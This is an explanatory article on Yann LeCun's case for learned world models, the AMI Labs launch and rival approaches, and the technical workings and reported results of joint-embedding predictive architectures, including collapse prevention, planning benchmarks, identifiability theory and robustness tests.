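In the ECCV talk, LeCun proposes to measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range it can learn quickly. He argues that a system trained for a task in advance is only applying a recipe, so exam results are weak evidence of intelligence. He rejects the term "artificial general intelligence" on the same grounds. He tells Manyika that human intelligence is specialised, because otherwise a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess. He still expects machines to match humans in all domains eventually.

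ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this with unfamiliar interactive games whose rules and goals a player has to work out without instructions. If a language model does well on them, that is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only apply what they learned in training.

LeCun answers the successes of language models by pointing to physical tasks that machines still can't do. A house cat can bounce off a wall and the furniture to reach the top of a tall cupboard. Engineers can build robots that are physically capable of this, but can't give them the intelligence to do it. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load a dishwasher almost without being taught, and no household robot can do the same. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Companies have billions of hours of driving data, yet no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

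These examples show that a good score on the ARC games does not guarantee success in a kitchen, because the games are clean and digital while a kitchen is cluttered and continuous. But the examples do not clearly favour LeCun's own solution.

A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 17 years seeing and moving. LeCun agrees, and takes this as evidence that people first learn a world model and can then pick up new skills quickly. But by the same reasoning, earlier training should count for language models too, so a model that works out a new game after training on much of the internet has also learned quickly because of long preparation.

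The self-driving example is weaker still. LeCun says that the cars closest to full autonomy do not owe their success to imitating huge amounts of driving data. They rely on a great deal of engineering, including explicitly built world models. That supports using world models designed by engineers, not ones learned from video. If the absence of a robot that can load a dishwasher counts against language models, it also counts against joint-embedding models.

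The evidence strongly supports only a narrower version of the premise, that current AI learns physical skills far more slowly than animals do. LeCun's company is trying to find out whether learned world models will close the gap.

### AMI Labs and the competing approaches

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on his appearance at the RAISE Summit in Paris, where he called language models useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence. His new company is AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, the term he prefers for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans. He is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive.

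AMI Labs' *Official launch* (March 10, 2026) announced that the company had raised $1.03 billion. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions led the round, and Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Temasek also invested. The investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion*. AMI Labs has offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore.

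AMI Labs says on its website that it wants to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. It repeats premise 4 almost word for word as the reason for its approach, and lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as applications. Nabla, a French digital health company, is an early partner. LeBrun told reporters not to expect a product within three months or revenue within six, because the work starts with fundamental research. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

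The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that LeCun gave no date for a first model at the launch. The visible results so far are research papers from people around him, and none has yet produced a machine that learns a household task as quickly as a ten-year-old. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that several papers from late May gave theoretical support to the joint-embedding approach but found that current models remain brittle. The most recent paper is the October study with Balestriero.

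Other well-known researchers share the goal but not all the premises. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis heads, develops Genie, a generator of interactive video, an approach at odds with premise 4. According to Leiphone, the hope behind such systems is that physical laws will emerge from the pixels once the next frame is realistic enough.

Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, agrees with LeCun that AI needs more than language. World Labs builds spatial consistency into its scene models, whereas LeCun wants the system to learn which properties of a scene to represent. World Labs has also raised about $1 billion, so investors have not settled on one approach either.

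Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, disagrees with LeCun about what a world model should be used for. LeCun wants a machine that uses its world model to pursue goals, while Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would use one to explain the world and assess risks without pursuing goals of its own.

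## How joint-embedding predictive architectures work

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the representation of missing data, such as a patch of an image, a stretch of video or the frame that follows a robot's action. Because the encoder also produces the targets, training can make them easier to predict instead of improving the predictions.

### One training step

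Suppose a robot pushes a ball along a table while a leaf flutters outside the window. A camera records a frame x before the push and a frame y after it. A training step then has four parts:

1. The encoder turns the frame before the push, called the context, into a representation E(x).
2. The encoder turns the frame after the push, called the target, into E(y).
3. The predictor takes E(x) and the action a, and computes a guess at E(y).
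4. The training program measures the distance between the guess and E(y).

This distance is the loss:

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The loss is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. For each batch of examples, an optimiser slightly changes the weights of both networks to lower the average loss. If the missing data are a patch of the same image, the predictor receives the position of the patch instead of an action.

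Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, w₁p and w₂q, where p is the ball's position and q is the leaf's. The push moves the ball from 0.4 to 0.6. The leaf is at +1 or −1 at random in every frame, say +1 before the push and −1 after it. With both weights at 1, E(x) is (0.4, 1) and E(y) is (0.6, −1). A good predictor outputs (0.6, 0), because it can predict the ball's position exactly but can do no better for the leaf than the average, 0. The loss is 0² + 1² = 1.

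For other weights, the loss is w₂². Training therefore lowers w₂ to 0, which removes the leaf from the representation but can leave the ball in it. If the model had to reproduce the frame itself, every misplaced leaf would add to the loss.

### Collapse

The weight of the ball, w₁, doesn't appear in that loss. If both weights are 0, the encoder outputs (0, 0) for every frame, and the predictor learns to output (0, 0) too. The loss is then 0, the lowest possible value, even though the encoder's outputs contain no information about the frames.

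In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) distinguish this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the representations vary but fill only a few of the available dimensions. An encoder whose 192 outputs all give the ball's position has undergone dimensional collapse. Training on labels or on reconstruction largely avoids the problem, because a constant output can't match different labels or reproduce different images.

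LeCun describes collapse in terms of energy, a number that should be low when x and y belong together and high when they don't. In a JEPA, the energy of a pair is its prediction error. A useful model gives low energy to a ball that moves as far as the push would send it, and high energy to a ball that jumps to the other end of the table. After a collapse, both have an energy of 0. Training on real pairs can only lower energy, so something else has to keep it high for mismatched pairs. Some methods also train on mismatched pairs, but a frame can be wrong in a great many ways. JEPAs mostly rely on one of the three methods below.

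### A slowly updated target encoder

Many JEPAs keep a second copy of the encoder, which computes only the targets. Its weights θ̄ follow the weights θ of the main encoder at a distance:

θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ

With m = 0.99, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the main encoder at each step. The optimiser also treats the copy's output as fixed (a stopped gradient), so it can lower the loss only by improving the guess, not by moving the target towards it.

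This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. If both copies output 0 for everything, the loss is 0 and further training doesn't change them. The method also needs memory for the second copy, and developers have to choose how fast that copy follows the first. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective, so theorists have only a limited understanding of why it works. In practice the loss may not fall steadily, and according to Balestriero and LeCun it is a poor guide to the quality of the representation. Developers have to check that quality separately, usually with labelled data.

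### Variance and covariance terms

VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun published in 2022, penalises the symptoms of collapse directly. It adds two terms that the training program computes over a batch. Without their constant factors, they are:

V = Σ max(0, 1 − σⱼ)

C = Σ cᵢⱼ²

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of the j-th number in the representation, and cᵢⱼ is the covariance of two different numbers, with each pair counted once. V penalises numbers that hardly vary, and C penalises numbers that repeat one another. If the ball's position has a standard deviation of 1 across the batch, the example gives these losses:

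| Representation | Prediction error | V | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ball and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball and ball again | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ball and leaf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball and leaf at half strength | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

With the extra terms, complete collapse is the worst option in the table. But as the last row shows, when a scene contains fewer predictable things than the representation has room for, these terms also reward the encoder for filling the leftover space with noise.

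Using more loss terms makes tuning harder, because each added term brings another weight. PLDM, a world model that builds on VICReg, has seven terms and six weights. Trying every combination of ten values per weight would take a million training runs, compared with ten for a method with one weight. Maes and colleagues also found that several of PLDM's terms jumped up and down during training.

In one small comparison, the variance and covariance terms nevertheless did better than a slowly updated target. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compared JEPAs trained both ways on navigation tasks. In one task, an agent had to go through a door to reach the far side of a wall. When the agent took short steps, planning succeeded in 55% of trials with the extra terms and 46% with the slow target. When it took longer steps, the rates were 89%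 and 43%. In random mazes, they were 54% and 4%. The networks were small and the environments simple, so the result may not carry over to large video models.

VICReg also fails to penalize some kinds of redundancy. Suppose the first number is a random value from a bell curve, and the second is the same value with its sign flipped half the time. Plotted against each other, the two form an X. Both have the right spread and their covariance is 0, so neither V nor C penalizes them, even though the second number adds only a sign to the information in the first.

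### SIGReg

*LeJEPA* uses a stronger constraint, called sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), to push the representations in a batch towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud that is densest in the middle and equally wide in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove, under some assumptions, that this shape keeps the errors of later readouts as small as possible when nobody knows in advance what the readouts will be for. If the cloud is narrow in one direction, a variable encoded along that direction is harder to read, because a little noise in the readout's training examples throws the estimate off.

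Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so SIGReg tests its shadows:

1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Project every representation s in the batch onto it, which gives one number each, h = u · s.
3. Measure how far the distribution of these numbers is from a standard bell curve.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

A theorem by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold justifies this by showing that two distributions are the same if they agree in every one-dimensional projection. The X, for example, fails the test when projected onto either of its diagonals, because half of its points land exactly on 0, which doesn't happen with a bell curve.

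For the third step, Balestriero and LeCun recommend the Epps–Pulley statistic:

T = N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

N is the number of representations in the batch, and w(t) is a weight that fades for large t. φ(t) is the average of e^(ith) over the batch, a standard way of describing a distribution by its frequencies. For a bell curve it is 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2. For a collapsed encoder every h is 0, so φ(t) is 1 everywhere, and the difference from the bell curve's values adds to the loss. Unlike tests that raise h to the third or fourth power, this one can't produce huge gradients when a few representations are far from the rest.

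The complete loss has a single weight λ to tune:

L_total = L + λ · SIGReg

Balestriero and LeCun used this method to train about 50 network designs on a ten-category set of photographs without a collapse. Simple readouts then classified between 91.5% and 95% of the images correctly. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, a large network reached 79%. The method works without a second encoder. Its training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with later accuracy, so developers can compare models without labels.

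SIGReg also has a drawback, because a round cloud in 192 dimensions suits a varied world better than a simple one. In Two-Room, a simulation in which an agent only moves between two rooms, LeWorldModel planned worse with SIGReg than PLDM did with its seven terms. Maes and colleagues suspect that this world has too few degrees of freedom to fill the cloud. The last row of the table above lists this problem.

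Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, find that trained LeJEPA representations don't follow the intended isotropic Gaussian, and argue that they can't. The prediction term makes a representation's length depend on its direction, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Their alternative, PolarReg, controls lengths and directions separately and reaches the same accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. If they are right, training does not reach the distribution that was proved optimal. SIGReg can still prevent collapse, because doing so requires much less than a perfect Gaussian.

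### From hidden patches to planning

I-JEPA, from 2023, applied the design to still images by predicting the representations of hidden patches. V-JEPA did the same for video in 2024. Both used a slowly updated target encoder. In Balestriero and LeCun's tests, an I-JEPA model with 632 million parameters averaged 78.5% on eight image datasets, while a LeJEPA model half its size reached 79.5% after a third as many passes through its training images.

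V-JEPA was strong at recognising motion. On Something-Something v2, a set of short clips in which people handle objects, a readout from V-JEPA recognised 74.3% of the actions, compared with 50.7% for a readout from DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images. DINOv2 was better at recognising objects in photographs. The two models were trained on different data, so their designs may not explain the whole difference. Neither I-JEPA nor V-JEPA took actions as input, so a planner could not use them to predict what a movement would lead to.

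*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) added actions and avoided collapse by freezing the pretrained DINOv2 encoder and training only a predictor on recorded movements. To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal and uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions whose predicted result is close to that encoding. It reached 90% of the goals on Push-T, the block-pushing task, while the generative world models DreamerV3 and IRIS, given no reward information, reached 30% and 32%. DreamerV3 did slightly better than DINO-WM on an easy maze.

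The form of the representation mattered as much as the encoder. DINO-WM represents each image patch with a separate vector. When Zhou and colleagues gave the predictor a single vector for the whole image, also from a DINO encoder, success on Push-T fell to 44%. They also found that random sampling with the cross-entropy method produced better plans than gradient descent, although LeCun considers the ability to plan by gradient descent a main advantage of continuous representations.

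### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder raised the score on Something-Something v2 to 77.3%. When it was used to predict what a cook would do one second later, the correct action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, against 27.6% for the best earlier system. Training on eleven times as many videos added only one percentage point to the average score on six recognition tasks.

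The researchers then froze this encoder and trained a new predictor, which has about 300 million parameters and takes actions into account. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC. They trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. Each action is seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The recordings included failures and had no labels for the task or whether it succeeded.

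The team tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate over a million robot recordings and then all of Droid, and with Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to the same data. The table gives success rates over ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
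|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | Not compared | Not compared |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | Not compared | Not compared |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

With so few trials, small differences could be due to chance. For instance, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at placing the cup than at grasping it, even though placing includes grasping. Its lead over Octo on the cup, however, is too large to be due to chance.

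V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took 4 minutes on the same graphics card. An attempt at picking up and placing an object takes 18 actions, so planning one takes about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos. V-JEPA 2-AC also examined ten times as many candidates per action, at about 2 milliseconds each, compared with about 300 for Cosmos. This is good evidence that planning without generating video takes less compute. It is weaker evidence that the predictions are better, because Cosmos may have failed partly because it examined too few candidates, and nobody had previously reported using it to control a robot.

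Sixteen seconds per action is still slow, and the planner looked only one action ahead in this comparison. It could pick up and place objects because the researchers supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one test the best move was 10 centimetres to the side, but the model's energy was lowest at about 5 centimetres in the same direction. Replanning after each action can correct this kind of error.

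### LeWorldModel and its successors

LeWorldModel returned to training the encoder and predictor together from pixels, using only the prediction loss and SIGReg. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. Because it reduces each frame to a single list of 192 numbers, it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and finishes a plan in under a second. Maes and colleagues report that it beat DINO-WM on a task with a two-jointed arm but did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions.

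Driving is a harder test. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried existing JEPA world models on recorded traffic scenes. DINO-WM and a related model planned accurately but took more than a minute per scene, while LeWorldModel was fast but planned poorly. Their own model, from New York University and AMI Labs, freezes a newer DINO encoder and trains a small network to compress the encoder's output 64-fold. A stopped gradient and SIGReg both protect this network from collapse. The model compares 256 candidate routes in 0.8 seconds and ends up an average of 4 metres from a goal that is about 20 metres away.

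The test is easier than real driving in one respect, because the goal is a photograph that the car's camera took at the end of the stretch. The model scores 67.3 out of 100 for driving, or 84.1 without the safety components. The lower full score is unsurprising, since the planner looks only for a route whose predicted end resembles the photograph and does not penalize collisions. With 8,192 candidate routes, the full score rises to 72.9. A policy that imitates human drivers reached 85.4 using the same compressed representations, so on this benchmark the learned model has so far been more useful as a source of features than as a planner.

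Another weakness is how JEPA planners measure the distance to the goal. They usually use the distance between two representations, but an agent separated from its goal by a wall may look close to it and still have a long way to go. Destrade and colleagues therefore trained the encoder so that distances between representations reflect the number of steps needed. Their best version raised the success rate in the wall task from 55% to 71% with short steps and from 89% to 96% with longer ones, and in the mazes from 54% to 63%.

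### What the encoder leaves out

Assran and colleagues give the exact position of every blade of grass in a field as an example of what a JEPA should ignore. But a detail can be hard to predict and still matter to a later decision, as with the child behind the parked van.

Suppose the scene contains a pedestrian instead of the leaf. The pedestrian is on the road (+1) or off it (−1) equally often, and stays in the same place from one frame to the next with probability 0.9. The best prediction of the next value is 0.8 times the present value, with a mean squared error of 0.36. Under the variance and covariance terms, a representation of the ball and the pedestrian has a total loss of 0.36, lower than any loss in the earlier table. So the encoder learns to represent the pedestrian rather than the leaf, as it should. But if a barge also moves along a canal beside the road at constant speed, its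 prediction error is 0, so an encoder with room for only two numbers keeps the ball and the barge and drops the pedestrian.

Real encoders have room for hundreds of numbers, so their choice is less stark, but predictability rather than importance still determines what they encode first. LeWorldModel shows signs of this. Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn its representations back into pictures, which showed the general scene correctly but partly lost the angle of the robot's gripper. The prediction error jumped when they abruptly moved an object to a random place in a recording, but did not rise significantly when they changed the object's colour instead. Ignoring colour is sensible for pushing blocks but not for driving, which requires recognising a red light.

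Defenders of the design can reply that predicting pixels has the same fault. A pixel loss weighs things by the area they cover, so a distant pedestrian counts for less than the sky. Training on rewards does teach a model what matters, but only for the rewarded task. TD-MPC2, which relies on rewards, reached none of its goals in the DINO-WM tests, which had no rewards. The objection still means that a low prediction error is no evidence that a JEPA has kept the information a particular decision needs, but it doesn't show that generative models are safer.

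### Connecting the representations to language

Researchers can connect a JEPA trained on video without text to a language model. Assran and colleagues trained a language model to take the output of V-JEPA 2 as additional input and answer questions about videos. The combined model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest and 76.9 on TempCompass, two sets of questions about videos. Both scores were the best at the time for a model of its size. VL-JEPA applies joint embedding to the answer, predicting a representation of the answer's text from the video and the question. A small decoder turns that representation into words when someone needs to read it.

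V-JEPA 2-AC takes its goals as photographs, and its planner compares lists of numbers without using the language model. Assran and colleagues leave goals stated in words to future work.

### In which senses a JEPA is explicit

Like the video encoder with its own predictor described earlier, a JEPA that takes actions as input is built as a separate component, but its variables are not named or specified.

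With SIGReg, the individual numbers have no fixed meaning because its target, an isotropic Gaussian, is the same in every direction. Rotating all the representations and adjusting the predictor to match would leave every distance and the loss unchanged. Putting speed into one number therefore gives no lower loss than spreading it over all 192.

Some variables can still be decoded from the embeddings. On Push-T, linear probe estimates from LeWorldModel had a correlation with the true values of 0.99 for the block's position and 0.90 for its angle, compared with 0.94 and 0.75 for PLDM.

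Few world models of any kind let a user query the state of an object or a physical parameter while the model is running. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 163 papers that present a working system, including five on JEPAs, and found only six systems that allow this.

Engineers can add names and rules by hand. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) used a model of the LeWorldModel type to rearrange blocks, with one prediction for each complete skill, such as stacking one block on another. In one version, people labelled the skills and wrote rules for when each was possible. This version solved over 90% of the tasks that needed up to six skills. The best version without labels did equally well on single skills, but on tasks of two to five skills its success rate fell to between half and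 three quarters of that level. Much of the labelled version's advantage came from the rules, which specified the actions possible at each point, rather than from the labels.

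## Whether the learned representation matches the world, and what happens when the world changes

A linear probe can show that a representation contains a certain variable, but only if a researcher has thought of that variable and has labelled examples of it. Knowing in advance that training recovers all the variables that matter would be better. In May 2026, Klindt and colleagues proved a result of this kind for LeJEPA, which pulls together the representations of related views, such as two video frames a moment apart, while SIGReg prevents collapse. Under certain conditions, the best possible encoder recovers the world's true variables up to a linear transformation, a property called linear identifiability.

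### The assumptions

The encoder has to recover N true variables z, such as positions and speeds, from camera images, and it outputs N numbers. The proof applies to worlds with these properties:

- *Independence*: neither a variable's value nor its next change carries information about the other variables.
- *Stationarity*: the variables have the same distribution in the later views as in the earlier ones.
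- *Additive noise*: the next value is a function of the present one plus a random disturbance that does not depend on the present value.

The variables must also follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), here with mean 0 and variance 1, and change by the rule

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is Gaussian noise drawn independently at each step, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's successive values. With ρ = 0.9, if a variable is 2, its next value has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44.

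Real scenes easily break these assumptions. Drivers leave longer gaps at higher speeds, so speed and distance are not independent. If a robot approaches its goal in every recording, the later frames show different positions from the earlier ones. Pedestrians may move less predictably near a crossing than along a pavement, in which case the noise depends on where they are.

### Why distortion lowers the correlation between views

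LeJEPA lowers the average squared distance between the representations of two successive views. SIGReg keeps the variance of each number in the representation at 1, so the average squared difference between a number's values in the two views is 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation. The encoder with the highest correlations therefore has the lowest loss.

Any feature the encoder might compute from z is a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, which can be chosen to be uncorrelated with one another. From one view to the next, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. For example, the quadratic part of a single variable is proportional to z² − 1, which is 3 at z = 2. If ρ = 0.9, the average value of z′² − 1 one step later is 0.81 × 4 + 0.19 − 1 = 2.43, which is ρ² × 3.

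If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of the feature's variance that belong to each part, its correlation is

r = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear feature reaches 0.9. A feature that is 90% linear and 10% quadratic by variance reaches 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891. Its loss is 0.218 instead of 0.2, so the optimiser can still lower the loss by removing the quadratic part.

At the minimum, every number in the representation is a linear combination of the true variables. SIGReg also keeps these numbers uncorrelated, so the representation can differ from the true variables only by a rotation or reflection. It then changes over time by the same rule as the true variables.

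SIGReg alone would not achieve this. Rotating each point in a round cloud about the centre, by an angle that grows with the point's distance from the centre, scrambles the two coordinates into a spiral but keeps the cloud's shape, so a test of the shape cannot detect the change. But the rotation can move nearby points further apart, which raises the distance between successive views.

### Why the guarantee needs a bell curve

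For other distributions, the feature with the highest correlation between views still preserves the order of a variable's values, but it stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If a robot joint's position z wanders evenly between stops at −1 and +1, its most predictable feature is sin(πz/2). Moving the joint from 0 to 0.5 changes this feature by 0.71, while an equal movement from 0.5 to 1 changes it by only 0.29.

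To show that only the bell curve avoids such distortion, Klindt and colleagues consider very short time steps. The undistorted variable z can then be the most predictable feature only if

K (log p(z))′ = −λz

where p is the variable's probability density, K the strength of the noise and λ the rate at which the feature loses its correlation. Integrating gives log p(z) = −λz²/(2K) plus a constant, which is a bell curve.

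A variable's values can follow a bell curve even when it moves in a way the theorem doesn't cover, such as changing sign at every step while it is between −1 and 1.

Klindt and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that, for a given mean and variance, the Gaussian distribution adds the least structure, and that quantities that combine many small influences tend towards it. They say that these are arguments rather than evidence. The assumption seems least plausible for some of the variables that decisions depend on most. For example, a door is open or shut, a traffic light has three colours, and the number of people on a crossing is usually zero.

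The mathematics is better supported. The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, although they assumed some standard background results.

### From simulated variables to a robot arm

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect encoder. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and let ε measure how far the numbers in the representation are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. The average squared distance between the representation and a rotated copy of the true variables is then at most

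D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

In the example with the quadratic distortion, δ is 0.018 and D is 0.1, which is exactly the quadratic share of the variance. If ε is 0, the error is at most 0.11. Nobody can calculate δ this way for real video, because the minimum depends on the correlation ρ of unobserved variables.

The method worked very well in simulations that met its assumptions. The researchers scrambled up to 2,048 Gaussian variables with a nonlinear network and trained an encoder of matching design to undo the scrambling. They measured success with R², the share of a variable's variance that a linear fit explains. R² was about 0.77 when the fit used the scrambled data and more than 0.999 when it used the learned representation. With 4,096 variables, R² for the learned representation fell to 0.66, but larger training batches brought it back above 0.999. VICReg did as well as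 SIGReg up to 2,048 variables.

When the encoder had fewer outputs than the world's eight true variables, it kept only some of the variables nearly intact and lost the rest. It is an open question which variables the encoder keeps.

Variables that change at different speeds cause a related problem. If a slow variable has a correlation of 0.99 between views, its square has a correlation of 0.99², or about 0.98. This is still higher than the correlation of a faster variable at 0.9, so an encoder with room for two features can keep the slow variable and its square and drop the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues found this failure in their own tests. It can be avoided only if the fastest variable changes less than twice as fast as the slowest. Street scenes are unlikely to meet this condition, because they contain both parked cars and running children.

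A harder test used a simulated robot arm with two joints. The encoder saw only images of the arm, and the true variables were the two joint angles. When the researchers drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. They then trained the encoder on 10,000 recordings of an arm controlled by a trained policy. The table shows some of the results. A negative R² means the fit did worse on new examples than guessing the average.

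| Frames between the two views | Representation explained by both angles | First angle read from representation | Second angle read from representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The true angles never linearly explained more than 0.5 of the representation. The individual angles were easier to decode, with values of up to 0.80 and 0.87, but the two maxima occurred at different frame intervals. These recordings break several assumptions at once. The angles are not Gaussian, one joint moves faster than the other, and an angle can jump from one end of its scale to the other. The experiment therefore can't show which of these lowers the scores.

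Klindt and colleagues conclude that training data should come from exploration that resembles a random walk, because a goal-directed policy visits only a small part of the possible states. Random exploration is possible with a simulated arm but not with a car in traffic. Most internet video also shows people acting with a purpose, so learning mainly from video, as LeCun plans, may not provide the kind of data that best fits the theorem.

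The theorem also does not cover the predictor that a planner needs, because LeJEPA has none. With a flexible predictor, the encoder could distort a variable and the predictor could compensate. This did not happen in a simulation with eight variables, where recovery was 0.989 without a predictor and 0.988 with a nonlinear one.

Photographs have no known list of true variables, so the test on ImageNet was whether linear readouts could recover nine properties that people had labelled. LeJEPA reached an average accuracy of 67.7%, compared with 65.6% for DINOv2, which had trained on far more images, and 55.5% for raw pixels. The method compares well with others, but linear readouts still often get the labelled properties wrong.

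### What a rotation does to a concept

Even if all the assumptions hold, the rotation matters as soon as an engineer wants to set a limit on a single variable. Suppose z₁ is a car's speed and z₂ its distance from the kerb, both in standard deviations from the average. An encoder that rotates them by 30 degrees outputs

h₁ = 0.87z₁ − 0.50z₂

h₂ = 0.50z₁ + 0.87z₂

A speed limit of z₁ ≤ 1 then becomes

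0.87h₁ + 0.50h₂ ≤ 1

A car with a speed of 1.2 and a distance of 1 has the representation (0.54, 1.47). If an engineer mistook h₁ for the speed, they would read the speed as 0.54 and conclude that the car was well below the limit. The correct weights give a speed of 0.87 × 0.54 + 0.50 × 1.47, or about 1.2, which is above the limit.

The weights have to come from labelled examples, since every rotation has the same training loss. In this noise-free case, two cars with different known speeds and positions provide two equations for the two weights. A representation of 192 numbers needs at least 192 labelled examples, and more if the measurements are noisy. The practical benefit of linear identifiability is that this modest amount of labelling is enough. If the encoder had mixed speed and distance nonlinearly, no fixed pair of weights would work everywhere.

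Many concepts, however, are not linear in the underlying variables. Suppose a car is equally likely to be to the left or right of the middle of its lane, and a linear probe recovers its sideways offset perfectly. A linear probe for the car's distance from the middle may still do no better than guessing, because offsets of −1 and +1 are the same distance away. An engineer can compute this distance from the offset, but for a concept such as "blocked road", someone would first have to work out which variables it depends on and how.

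Klindt and colleagues also prove that if the encoder recovers the true variables up to a rotation, and no rotation changes the cost function, the best plan in the representation is also the best plan in the true variables. The usual cost, the distance to a goal, meets this condition as long as the state and the goal rotate together. For example, if the goal is 3 units away in one variable and 4 in the other, it is 5 units away in a straight line, however the encoder rotates the axes.

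In a test on the two-jointed arm with 30 pairs of starting points and goals, paths planned with the encoder trained on Gaussian samples were not longer, within statistical error, than paths planned with the true angles. Paths from the encoder trained on the policy's recordings were longer.

A speed limit does not meet the theorem's condition, because rotating a state changes its speed component and can turn a state that satisfies the limit into one that violates it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a planner will respect a limit on a single named variable, and many guardrails would be limits of this kind. This is an inference from the condition, and Klindt and colleagues do not test such limits. An engineer can still write the limit with weights from labelled examples, as above, but any error in the weights becomes an error in the limit.

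The planning theorem also assumes that the model correctly predicts the effects of actions. The encoder's guarantee does not establish this, so the system still has to learn those effects from data.

### Planning after a change of colour, size or shape

A representation can match the world it was trained on and fail when that world changes. Maes and colleagues used their platform, stable-worldmodel, to test this on Push-T, the block-pushing task. They trained all the models on recordings of an expert. In the standard test, the start and the goal came from the same expert recording, 25 steps apart, and the planner had 50 steps to reach the goal. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM succeeded in over 90% of these trials.

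A separate robustness test changed one property of the scene at a time, such as the colour of the agent that pushes the block. The table gives the success rates for some of these changes.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the canvas | 6% | 6% | 10% |
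| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Position of the target mark | 32% | 18% | 4% |

Even without any change, success rates in the robustness test are far lower than in the standard test. According to a caption in the paper's appendix, the robustness test took its starts and goals from recordings of random movements instead of expert ones. This difference alone reduced LeWorldModel's success from 94% to 50.8% and DINO-WM's from 92% to 20%, although the scene looked the same and obeyed the same physics. Changing the agent's colour therefore reduced LeWorldModel's success from 50.8% to 12%.

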